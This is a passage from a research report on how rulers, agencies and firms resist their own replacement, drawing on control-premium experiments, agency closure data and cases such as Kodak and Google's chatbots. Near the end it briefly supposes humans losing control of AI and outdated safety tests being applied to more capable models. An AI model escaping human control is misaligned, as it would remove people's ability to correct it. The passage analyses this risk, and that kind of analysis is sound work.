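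A principal who cared only about payoffs would value the two lotteries equally. On average, the principals valued the lottery that matched the handover 16.7% more highly, which means they had demanded that much extra before they would let somebody else decide. In a follow-up study with the same main title, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the procedure in Cologne with 60 individual principals and found a premium of 17.0%. The premium was positive even in games where both projects paid both players the same, so the principals weren't just trying to get the project they liked better.

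*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) tested a simpler case, with no boss and no conflict of interest. Participants estimated how likely they and a partner each were to answer a quiz question correctly, then chose which of the two to bet on. By their own estimates, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings 56.4% of the time, but they did it 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings as a result. Overconfidence cannot explain this gap, because the comparison uses each participant's own estimates. *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016) also found that people paid to keep control and that overconfidence did not explain it.

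Participants varied widely around these averages. In the working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported that the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to bet on their partner. It seems plausible that people who enjoy control are more likely to seek high office. If so, experiments on students will underestimate how much leaders value control.

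*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) compared three possible motives for the premium in France and Japan: independence from others, power over others and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. An official with this motive would get little comfort from keeping their title and staff if an AI system made the decisions.

### Applying the results to institutions

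Institutions often decide through committees, which might care less about control than individuals do. Buffat and colleagues tested this with 30 two-person teams, who could discuss each choice in an online chat and had to agree on it. The teams' average premium was 17.6%, almost the same as for individuals. It was 8.6% for the 21 teams whose members were both content with how they made decisions, and 38.7% for the nine in which somebody felt excluded or had given up. It isn't clear that conflict caused the higher premium, because nine teams is a very small sample and Buffat and colleagues sorted the teams by a questionnaire after the experiment.

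In the simplified model, these premiums raise the pension that would persuade a ruler to adopt the technology even if removal were certain:

| Decision maker | Premium on control | Pension needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | 0% | 95 |
| Team without conflict | 8.6% | 103 |
| Individual | 17.0% | 111 |
| Team with conflict | 38.7% | 132 |

If a technology brings large gains, its supporters could easily afford to pay 17% more, so the premium alone would rarely prevent a buyout that everyone trusted. The lack of an enforceable promise is a much bigger obstacle.

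When nobody offers a pension, the premium may make no difference. A ruler who adopts the technology and stays in office still has control, so the premium raises the value of adopting and blocking by the same proportion, and the highest chance of removal the ruler would accept stays at about 0.37. If the AI instead takes over the decisions and leaves the ruler with only the office and its income, the premium applies only to blocking. The value of blocking then rises from 95 to 111, and the highest acceptable chance of removal falls to about 0.26. The models therefore probably underestimate resistance to AI that would take over an institution's decisions while leaving its leaders in office.

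A premium of 17% may not apply to a decision about a whole country. Participants in these experiments typically earned the equivalent of $20 to $40. Buffat and colleagues found that doubling the stakes did not change their main results, which suggests that the premium grows with the amount at stake. But doubling a small sum is weak evidence about stakes of billions. If control is worth a fixed amount of pleasure, the premium would be negligible next to the other gains and losses.

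The length of the handover could have the opposite effect. Principals in Zurich gave up control for a single round and could keep it in the next. A government that hands decisions to a transformative AI may never get them back, and might reasonably demand much more in return. If it can take control back, the reaction to being overruled suggests it may end a trial after a few visible disagreements, even when the system is performing well.

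The participants also had no careers to protect, and no law limited their choices. The head of a tax agency might want to keep control as much as any principal in Zurich, but the legislature can take the decision away. The premium should matter most at the top of a government, where nobody can overrule the decision-maker.

Leaders may accept a handover more readily if they keep a small say in the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* summarises a finding from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly alter the prediction. People's willingness to rely on AI may have changed a lot since then. But if the finding still holds, a right to make small adjustments could make leaders less likely to block a handover, with little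 downside, provided that officials don't use it to overturn the decisions that threaten them.

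## How often public bodies end, and how they resist ending

Many social scientists have argued that organisations come to serve their own survival, whatever their founders wanted. If that is right, an agency that AI could replace will probably resist being replaced. Records of how long public bodies last give some idea of whether that resistance would work.

### Why organisations might put survival first

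Writing about Europe's socialist parties in 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels wrote that a large party needs full-time leaders, who come to control its money and newspapers and depend on their posts for a living. He argued that these leaders then avoid anything that might destroy the party, even when its cause requires the risk.

Robert Merton argued in 1940 that organisations train and reward officials for following rules, and that in time the rules matter more to the officials than the purpose behind them. This can happen without anyone being selfish. A tax inspector who thinks this way might reject an accurate AI system because it skips a required form.

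Philip Selznick (1949) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that Congress set up in 1933 to develop a poor region. The Authority won the support of powerful local farming interests by giving them a share in its decisions, and they used that share to change its policies. It still exists, but it gave up part of its original purpose to win that support.

Anthony Downs (1967) expected agencies to gain allies among their clients and in the legislature as they age, which makes older agencies less likely to end. William Niskanen (1971) argued that officials want bigger budgets because these bring them more pay, power and status. The legislature doesn't know what an agency's work really costs, so the agency can get more money than the public would choose to spend. This explains growth better than survival, though officials who want a bigger budget presumably also want their agency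 to survive.

Selection could produce the same pattern without any of these motives. Suppose that half of all new agencies face a 10% risk of closure every year, the other half face a 1% risk, and no agency can change its risk. The average risk is 5.5% in the first year. Twenty years later, it is about 2.2% among the surviving agencies, because they are mostly the ones that were safer from the start. Older agencies would therefore seem to have learned how to survive even if none had.

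Patrick Dunleavy (1991) argued instead that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budget. In his theory of "bureau-shaping", they prefer to run a small expert staff close to ministers and are happy to pass routine work to other bodies or contractors. A tax agency head with these preferences might welcome an AI system that replaced thousands of clerks, and object only when it began to advise the minister.

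### The American record

The belief that government agencies rarely end comes in large part from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman listed 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. Only 27 (15%) had ended.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure given in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of the research. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed 63 bodies from the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, and found that only 16 still existed in 2007.

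| Record | Agencies | Ended | Rough risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman: alive in 1923, checked in 1973 | 175 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
| Lewis: created 1946–97, followed to 1997 | 426 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues: created 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 63 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% |

The last column shows the number of endings divided by the total years the agencies existed. For Kaufman's agencies, it instead shows the constant risk of ending that would leave 148 of 175 in existence after 50 years. Lewis's agencies ended at more than ten times the rate of Kaufman's.

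Much of this gap comes from which agencies Kaufman left out. His counts of surviving and closed agencies could not include any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. This omission matters because 54% of New Deal bodies lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, many of which did the core work of the state and had already survived their riskiest years. He admitted that his choice was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

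How often agencies end also depends on how an ending is defined. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it disappears along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. Renaming an agency doesn't count, nor does moving it whole into a larger one. But an agency can meet this definition while most of its staff carry on working.

Three public bodies that ended in 1995 differed in how much of their staff or work survived. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. The National Biological Service also ended, but most of its staff and work moved to the Geological Survey. When the Interstate Commerce Commission ended, its remaining duties went to a new Surface Transportation Board. Each case counts as one ending, as does the closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985.

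Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, concluded that the federal government often ends agencies but rarely gives up the commitments those agencies carried out. In the past, an agency's legal existence was much less secure than its function. AI could reverse this by taking over an agency's work while the agency still legally exists. The closure records contain few cases in which an agency lost its function first.

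### What raises the risk of closure

Lewis traced many endings to changes of political control. An agency's yearly risk of being ended was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties split them. Agencies created when one party held both, and that later faced a government in which the other party held both, were about 20% less likely to survive ten years. War more than doubled the risk, because presidents reorganise the government to fight. An agency with its own statute was about half as likely to end as one created by executive action.

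Lewis found that neither having a separate line in the budget nor the size of an agency's first budget had a clear effect on how long it lasted. This is some evidence against the idea that agencies survive through their own strength, since larger ones should then last longer. But budget is a crude measure of strength. A small agency with strong support in Congress may be much harder to close than a large one with little support.

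Public bodies can end even when the party that created them is in power. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress. Many had dealt with an emergency that was over. The eight relief organisations lasted 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Bodies that Congress had created by law averaged 37 years, and the others 23. These are raw averages, so being created by law may have prolonged survival less than they suggest. But Boin and colleagues concluded from their fuller analysis that an agency's original design affects its survival, in ways that change as it ages.

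Carpenter and Lewis used Lewis's data to test how an agency's age affects its risk of being closed. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mostly from rare events, usually failures, and that closing it is costly and hard to reverse. They therefore expected politicians to wait and see, so that the risk would start low, rise as bad news came in, and then fall as the remaining agencies proved acceptable. Downs's argument implies instead that the risk is highest when an agency is created and falls from then on.

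The data fit the first pattern better, though the timing of the peak is uncertain. Carpenter and Lewis estimate that it comes two to twelve years after creation, depending on the method. The later fall in risk could come from the alliances that Downs described, from politicians' learning, or from selection, as in the example above. We cannot determine which from a curve of closures by age.

Carpenter and Lewis's most surprising result is that agencies were more likely to survive when the government ran a large deficit, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. An agency under persistent deficits was over 15 percentage points more likely to last 50 years than one under surpluses. They explain this by the cost of closure. The government has to pay for staff severance and relocation, make concessions to the agency's supporters, and pay another body to do the same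 work. Part of the effect may instead arise because governments with money to spend create large new agencies that absorb small ones. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank and lost statistical significance in one of their three models.

If closure costs do protect agencies, AI might weaken that protection. A government that could hand an agency's work to an AI system already running elsewhere would not need to build a replacement, so a deficit might become a reason to close the agency.

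### International organisations

Many international organisations have died, although one might expect them to be especially hard to end because they answer only to their member states, which often disagree. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died. Their average age at death was 23, and about half had died within two decades of their founding.

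States deliberately dissolved, merged or replaced nearly three quarters of the organisations that ended. Another 48 lapsed through inactivity, and only four ended because their founding treaties expired. Many ended amid war or upheaval. Eight organisations, 19% of those then in existence, ended between 1910 and 1919, compared with one in the decade before. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later *What Kills International Organizations?* also identifies external shocks as a leading factor.

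An organisation's own powers did not always save it. The European Commission for the Control of the Danube, founded in 1856, had its own ships, police and courts. It survived the Austro-Prussian War and adapted to Germany's defeat in the First World War, but it ended in 1939 after power in Eastern Europe shifted away from the states that supported it.

Large size and broad scope seem to help organisations survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, though 21 major ones have died since 1815. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with worldwide membership or several broad functions survive better, which she explains by their ability to shift effort when their work in one region or on one issue fails. This also fits the theory that staff who have run out of work look for more, since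 a broad mandate gives them more places to look.

An organisation can survive formally after it has lost its function. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 international economic organisations year by year from 1948 to 2013. An organisation was alive if it was active and its members traded with each other at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict. It was a "zombie" if it kept meeting but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. Over the whole period, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

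Gray attributes much of the difference to whether an organisation can attract good staff and whether member states let them act. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, put its headquarters in Guyana when the country was fairly prosperous, but had trouble filling senior posts as crime and poverty there grew worse.

The trade test is harsh because a secretariat cannot make firms trade. It also misclassifies organisations that have taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a more recent policy brief, Gray lists "change" as a separate state, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death.

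### Finding a new purpose

In goal succession, an organisation adopts a new purpose once its old one is fulfilled or gone. The standard example is the March of Dimes, a charity that Roosevelt founded in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. It collected small donations from millions of Americans and spent them on patients' care and on research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In 1955 a large trial showed that the vaccine worked, and polio cases in the United States soon fell steeply. The foundation still had a national network of staff and volunteers, but there was less and less polio to fight. In 1958 it took up birth defects, and it later added premature birth.

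The foundation paid for the research that removed its reason to exist, which is close to the opposite of blocking it, although people usually tell this story as proof that organisations resist closing. Its leaders may have found this easier because a charity can choose another disease, while the head of an agency whose statute names a single task cannot choose another task. If so, a promise of new work might make a threatened agency less likely to obstruct its replacement. This is only one case, though, and it is famous because the charity survived, while few people remember the charities that succeeded and closed.

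A public agency can do something similar if legislators cooperate. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976), a hostile but detailed account, describes how the US Federal Energy Administration tried to outlive its expiry date. The government had created its predecessor in late 1973 to handle the Arab oil embargo. When the embargo ended five months later, the agency already had a larger goal, "energy independence", which would justify its existence for as long as another embargo was possible.

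The agency also gained legal duties. Congress kept passing energy laws and had nobody else to administer them, so the agency became responsible for oil price controls, emergency reserves, appliance labels and car efficiency standards. When critics asked why it should continue, its officials could point to work that Congress had ordered, much of it on their recommendation.

Meanwhile the agency cultivated its supporters. A staff of 46 dealt with Congress and answered 600 telephone calls a week. The publicity office, which once had 225 of the agency's 3,500 employees, produced colouring books with a mascot called Energy Ant. Four days after the Senate began hearings on whether to extend the agency, its head signed an agreement with a rival energy agency on how to divide their responsibilities. A House subcommittee that would probably have lost its purpose without the agency gave it a friendly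 hearing.

The threat of closure also gave legislators leverage over the agency. Several members of Congress pressed it to help a businessman who wanted subsidies for an oil refinery. One of them sat on the committee considering the extension and wrote the demand into the bill. The agency opposed the amendment. A more desperate agency might have agreed, as the Tennessee Valley Authority had when it needed local support.

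Washington Monthly thought the agency was full of people who believed in their work, and their sincerity probably made them more persuasive. They won an 18-month extension, less than half the time they had wanted. The new Department of Energy absorbed the agency in October 1977, before the extension had run out, but many of the agency's functions continued.

### The US closures of 2025

Until 2025, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) managed most American foreign aid and employed about 10,000 people. Decisions made outside the agency ended it. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Two weeks later, after staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had moved in, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was USAID's acting head. In March Rubio said he had cancelled 83% of its programmes. On 1 July the State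 Department took over what remained.

Inside USAID, officials had few ways to resist. The administration put dozens of senior staff on leave in January, after accusing the agency of trying to get round the pause. It also put two security officials on leave after they refused to give DOGE staff access to restricted material. Unions and aid groups sued. One judge blocked the mass suspension of employees for two weeks, then allowed it. In March another judge found that DOGE's part in the dismantling had probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later.

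According to Lewis's findings, USAID should have been protected by its age, which was more than 60 years, and its basis in statute. Congress had kept it as a separate agency in a 1998 law that abolished two other foreign affairs agencies, the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Lewis's *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), both lost their identity in 1999, when the State Department took over their functions. But USAID was created when Democrats held the presidency and Congress, and in 2025 Republicans held both, which is the combination with the highest risk of termination in Lewis's data.

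USAID's statute protected it less than one would expect. Congress passed no law in 2025 to abolish the agency, but the administration removed its staff, money and work. In this report's terms for obsolescence, USAID lost its function while it still existed in law. In July Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid, which made a revival harder.

Other bodies resisted more openly. Staff at the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984, turned DOGE away from their building in March, but DOGE got in within days with police help. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, and an appeals court suspended that ruling in June. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to radio and television stations, began to close in August after Congress withdrew $1.1 billion of its funding.

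The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lasted longer. Its employees' union sued in February, and in March a judge blocked the administration from dismantling it. The legal fight continued for the rest of the year, and the bureau still existed at the end of it. Even this success depended on an outsider, because the staff could sue but needed a court to keep the bureau open.

### Agencies' resistance or outsiders' choices?

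Outsiders' choices predict whether a public body survives better than its own strength does. Closures vary with who controls the government, whether there is a war, and whether the founders established the agency by statute. Budget size, the closest measure of an agency's own strength in the data, has no clear effect. The closures of 2025 fit this pattern, as does the Federal Energy Administration, which fought skilfully but still lost its independence within two years.

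The comparison is somewhat biased against resistance, because lobbying is harder to record than party control. Carpenter and Lewis did not measure each agency's interest-group support, which would have required figures for more than 6,500 agency-years. Resistance may also work by discouraging politicians from trying to abolish an agency. Republicans tried and failed to abolish the Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy in the 1990s, but nobody can count the agencies that politicians left alone because they expected a fight.

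Resistance probably has more influence over when an agency ends and what happens to its work than over whether it ends. For a tax agency facing an AI system that could replace it, this suggests that officials' objections could delay the change by a year or two, and perhaps secure a continuing role for some of them, but would not stop a president and legislature who had agreed to go ahead. That is good if the system is excellent, but the officials would be just as easy to overrule if it were dangerous and they were right to object.

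Every agency in the American record had a president, a legislature or a court above it with some power over its fate, and even international organisations answer to their member states. But a national government that controlled transformative AI would have only voters, rival states and its own internal divisions to contend with. The low survival rates of agencies are therefore no reason to expect a government to be as easy to replace.

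## Studies of firms whose products faced replacement

Companies more often close because their customers switch to a competitor's better product than because a legislature shuts them down, which is rare. A company can usually see the switch coming and could sell the replacement itself. Economists have measured when companies sell the replacement, when they wait, and when they buy it and keep it off the market.

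### Two opposed incentives

Suppose a company is the only seller of a product and earns 100 from it. A better product is now possible. The table shows what the company and a newcomer would each earn, before paying for development.

| | Established company | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The newcomer launches it | 30 | 90 |
| The established company launches it | 150 | 0 |

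The two companies earn only 120 between them if the newcomer launches, because they then compete and cut their prices.

If the established company has no rivals to fear, it gains only 50 from launching, since the new profit of 150 replaces the old 100. A newcomer has no old profit to lose and gains 90. If development costs 70, only the newcomer would pay for it. The loss of old sales to a firm's own new product is called cannibalisation. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed that it gives a secure monopolist less reason to innovate than an outside inventor has. Acemoglu and Robinson later adapted this replacement effect to rulers.

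Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, so nobody could take its market while it waited. He also found that the monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally smaller for more valuable inventions. If the new product earned 1,000 instead of 150, the established company would gain 900, almost as much as a newcomer would. His analysis covers inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have more reason than a newcomer to launch a new product, including one of higher quality. A monopolist sets the prices of both products, while a newcomer has to compete with the old one.

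Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by assuming that newcomers can compete for the patent. If a newcomer will launch unless the established company launches first, waiting leaves the established company with 30, not 100. Launching first is then worth 120 to the established company and 90 to the newcomer, so the established company should outspend the newcomer, even if it is worse at research.

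In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that this result holds only if patents cannot be sold. If they can, the company that is better at research wins the race. In the example, a newcomer with the patent could sell it to the established company for between 90 and 120, so the monopoly might still survive.

With the same numbers, the established company can also profit by buying the new product and shelving it. Suppose the newcomer already has the patent but still has to spend 70 on development. The project is worth 20 to the newcomer. Before subtracting the purchase price, the established company would make 80 by buying the project and finishing it, or 100 by buying it and doing nothing. Without the purchase it would make 30, so it can offer up to 70 for the project and then abandon it. At any price between 20 and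 70, both companies gain, but their customers never get the better product.

So whether an established company delays or hurries depends largely on whether it expects somebody else to launch.

### Hard disk drives

Desktop computers stored data on 5.25-inch disks in the 1980s and mostly on 3.5-inch disks in the 1990s. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied this change using annual trade reports on 178 drive makers over 23 years. The industry went through four such changes. Only about half of the established makers ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

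Igami built a model covering 1981 to 1998 to examine why the established makers were slow, which dates alone cannot show. In the model, each maker of the old drives could quit, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to start making the new ones as well. It made this choice every year, and newcomers could enter or stay out. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers would swap one kind of drive for the other, and from that what a firm would earn with any given number of rivals. He then looked for the one-off costs that best explained the firms' actual choices.

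Finally, he removed one motive at a time and ran the model again. The table shows how far established makers lagged behind newcomers in the share that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model | Lag in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No motive to get ahead of rivals | 16.5 |
| No cost advantage for established makers | 51.7 |

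Igami removed cannibalisation by splitting each established maker into two independent businesses, one for each kind of drive. That closed about half the gap. In the version he published in 2017, cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap.

The motive that Gilbert and Newbery described also influenced the established makers, which would have been even slower to adopt the new drives without it. Their estimated chance of adopting the drives in a given year rose to 37% by 1988 and then fell to about 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and a latecomer had little to gain. Companies that believe they will soon be too late to gain much have a strong reason to hurry.

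The cost advantage is harder to interpret. Newcomers' one-off costs were more than twice as high, but they could have recovered most of that money by selling their businesses later. Igami thinks newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself. The model also assumes that every firm correctly foresaw demand and production costs, so it can't account for managers who doubted that small drives would sell.

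Disk drives are also only one industry, and an unusually well-studied one. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, which explains why successful firms often lose to newcomers, grew out of his research on the same disk drive makers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers have seldom tested whether the theory holds elsewhere.

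Igami simulated a broad patent on the new drives, announced in advance, that would have slowed adoption by keeping most firms out. Buyers would have lost about 14% of their benefit up to 1998, but the combined benefit to buyers and firms would have stayed about the same because fewer firms would have paid to develop the same product.

### Drug companies that buy rival projects and end them

In the early 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug, which it sold as Acthar for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, argued that Questcor did this to protect its monopoly.

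A single case like this shows that companies can buy a product and shelve it, but not how often they do. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner. They counted a project as overlapping if it treated the same kind of condition, by the same mechanism, as one of the buyer's drugs. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than non-overlapping ones.

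Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, were made to end the purchased project. In a given year, 13.4% of overlapping purchased projects showed some progress, compared with 17.5% of other purchased projects. They assumed that projects bought to be ended never progress, and that all other overlapping projects progress at the normal rate. On those assumptions, about 23% of overlapping purchases must have been made to end the project to bring the rate down from 17.5% to 13.4%. Since 22.7% of all purchased projects overlapped, that makes 5.3% of all acquisitions. Comparing instead with projects that nobody bought, which progressed at a rate of 19.9%, gives 7.4%.

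The method therefore doesn't identify which purchases were meant to end a rival project. It attributes a statistical shortfall to such purchases, but the shortfall might have other causes. The buyers might have kept only the best projects, but the result also holds for purchases of companies with a single drug. They might have wanted the scientists, but only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did filed 30% fewer patents afterwards. The overlapping projects might already have been failing, but then the buyers would presumably have paid less for them, and they didn't.

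Intent is harder to establish. In the example above, a company that bought the project in good faith would still shelve it once it compared 80 with 100. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that purchases of overlapping projects, unlike other purchases, cluster just below the value at which companies must notify the competition authorities. This is difficult to explain unless some buyers wanted to avoid scrutiny.

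Companies ended overlapping projects mainly where they faced few competitors and their own patents had a long time to run, which is where they stood to lose the most sales to a new drug. Patients clearly lose when a company ends work on a promising drug. The overall effect is less certain, because the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new projects. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that allowing such acquisitions is a good way to encourage new projects.

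### What a sense of threat does to a firm

These studies treat a company as if it calculated its profits and acted on the answer. But in 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate decisions at the top and fall back on what they already know how to do, a pattern called threat rigidity.

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of American newspapers facing the internet qualified this idea. He distinguished a firm's failure to invest in a new technology from its failure to change how it works. When editors and publishers saw the internet as a threat, they invested in it, but they ran their websites much like their newspapers, with print staff in charge and print stories on the page. Newspapers that set up a separate internet unit did better, because its staff could treat the internet as an opportunity.

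Later evidence supports only part of this. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated the study with German booksellers and European mobile phone operators, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a summary from ESCP business school. Fear of loss freed money only when managers felt they had moderate control over events. The prospect of a gain could also free money, provided that managers thought the change important and felt strongly in control. The finding about separate units held up better.

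A tax agency could easily repeat the newspapers' mistake. If its leaders feared replacement, they might spend heavily on AI but use it to process the same forms in the same order.

### Kodak

Kodak is a famous example of a company that failed because it protected its old product. In 1975 one of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built the first digital camera, which took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture on a cassette tape. His managers were reluctant to tell anyone about it. Kodak made most of its money from film, which digital cameras do not need. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

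Kodak took digital cameras seriously. In 1981 its head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, studied whether they could replace film, and concluded that they could but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. His estimate was, if anything, too pessimistic, since film sales kept growing until about 2000. Kodak spent billions of dollars on digital technology, began selling a professional digital camera in 1991, and in 2005 sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

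But these cameras made little or no money. A Harvard Business School case reported that Kodak was losing about $60 on each one in 2001. Willy Shih, who ran its consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, later argued that film had been profitable because it was so hard to make that few companies could compete. Almost any electronics company could buy the parts for a digital camera and assemble one. Phones then took most of the camera market.

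In the numerical example, this is like changing the 150 to 20. No launch date would have made the new product as profitable as the old one. Kodak may well have moved too slowly, but cannibalisation probably explains less of its decline than people usually assume. Its Japanese rival Fujifilm lost its film business just as quickly. Fujifilm survived mainly by using its knowledge of chemistry to make other things, including cosmetics and films for flat screens, so its survival is more like that of the March of Dimes than that of a company that won the race for digital cameras.

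Kodak's shareholders might have done better if its leaders had given up sooner, sold film for as long as people wanted it and paid out the profits. By that standard, they tried too hard to save the company. This reverses the usual lesson, but it fits the distinction between an institution's survival and the interests it is supposed to serve.

### Google's chatbots

Well before ChatGPT, Google had most of what it needed to release a chatbot. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. In May 2021 it demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA. Two of the engineers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, and they left that year to found Character.AI. By August 2022 Google was letting small groups try a restricted version of LaMDA.

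OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in the United States and Britain less than four months later.

Cannibalisation is an obvious explanation for the delay. Google earned most of its income from advertisements beside search results, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on them. Chatbots were also expensive. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. A US judge later ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, so it was fairly close to the secure monopolist in Arrow's analysis.

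Google's leaders gave a different reason. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then its head of AI research, told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. This was a real concern. After Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. When Google put AI-written answers at the top of its search results in May 2024, one advised people to add glue to pizza.

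The timing suggests that competition mattered more than accuracy, because chatbots did not become reliable between November and March. However, ChatGPT showed that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation. Both explanations therefore predict a delay followed by a sudden release. Internal estimates of lost advertising, made before 2022, would help distinguish them.

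Google has since put the new technology into search, the product it seemed to threaten. It merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and brought Shazeer and De Freitas back in 2024, in a deal reported at $2.7 billion. In May 2025 it offered all American users a version of search that works like a chatbot. Its search advertising revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024. If Google had delayed the technology to protect that revenue, it overestimated the danger, at least for those years.

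### An AI company and its next model

AI companies replace their own products far more often than Kodak did, and each new model takes customers from the last. Cannibalisation should seldom hold them back, because a rival's model would soon take the same customers. Suppose the new product in the example is so good that nobody will buy the old one. Whoever launches it earns 150 and the other company earns nothing. The established company then has as much to gain as a newcomer, because it will lose its old profit of 100 whichever company launches the new product.

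The old profit matters again if the company has no serious rivals. An AI industry with one dominant company, or a few companies that had agreed to wait, should therefore release new models more slowly. Economists normally consider such delay a harm of monopoly, but it would protect the public if the next model were dangerous. The protection would be weak because, by Arrow's reasoning, the replacement effect shrinks as the new product becomes more valuable, and a transformative AI would probably be worth many times more than any existing AI business.

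Buying rivals to end their projects should also work less well in AI than in the drug industry. A patent can stop other companies from selling the same molecule, but AI methods spread through published research and staff who change jobs, as they did when Google's engineers left. A company that bought one competitor and shut down its project would still face the others.

We can learn much less from the studies of firms about a product that could end its maker's control over it. The company's choice is then like that of the ruler in the simplified model. Suppose the old product earns a profit of 100 and the new one would earn 150, ignoring development costs. A company without rivals launches the new product if the risk of losing everything is below one in three. If a rival is about to launch a product that carries the same risk and would make the old one worthless, waiting is worth nothing,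 so the company launches unless it is certain to lose everything. Competition corrects the slowness that Arrow described, but in this case it also removes the only selfish reason for caution.

None of the drive makers faced a choice like this. When they failed, the laws, courts and customers around them stayed in place, and other firms hired their engineers. An investor could also own shares in both Kodak and Canon and lose little when Kodak failed. If humans lost control of AI, it would make no difference which companies' shares investors owned. When a competitor or a buyer ends their company, executives can move to another one or leave with a generous payment. They could do neither after a loss of control, so if they believe it could happen, they have more reason to be careful about it than about ordinary failure.

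The research on threat also suggests that an AI company afraid of a competitor may put more money into its next model while keeping the routines it developed for earlier ones. If those routines include its safety tests, the company could be checking a much more capable system with methods designed for a weaker one, without anyone having decided to take that risk.

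## Historical cases of rulers and agencies facing their own replacement

Rulers who lose power rarely have anywhere comparable to go, so they have more reason to resist than the managers of a failed disk drive maker, who could look for work at another one. The Habsburg and Russian courts resisted in the early nineteenth century by holding back railways and factories. But Japan's feudal elite, the British House of Lords, General Franco's parliament and an American airline regulator all gave way to changes that ended or reduced their power. In 1946, states failed to agree on a plan that would have taken atomic energy out of national control.

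### Railways in Austria and Russia

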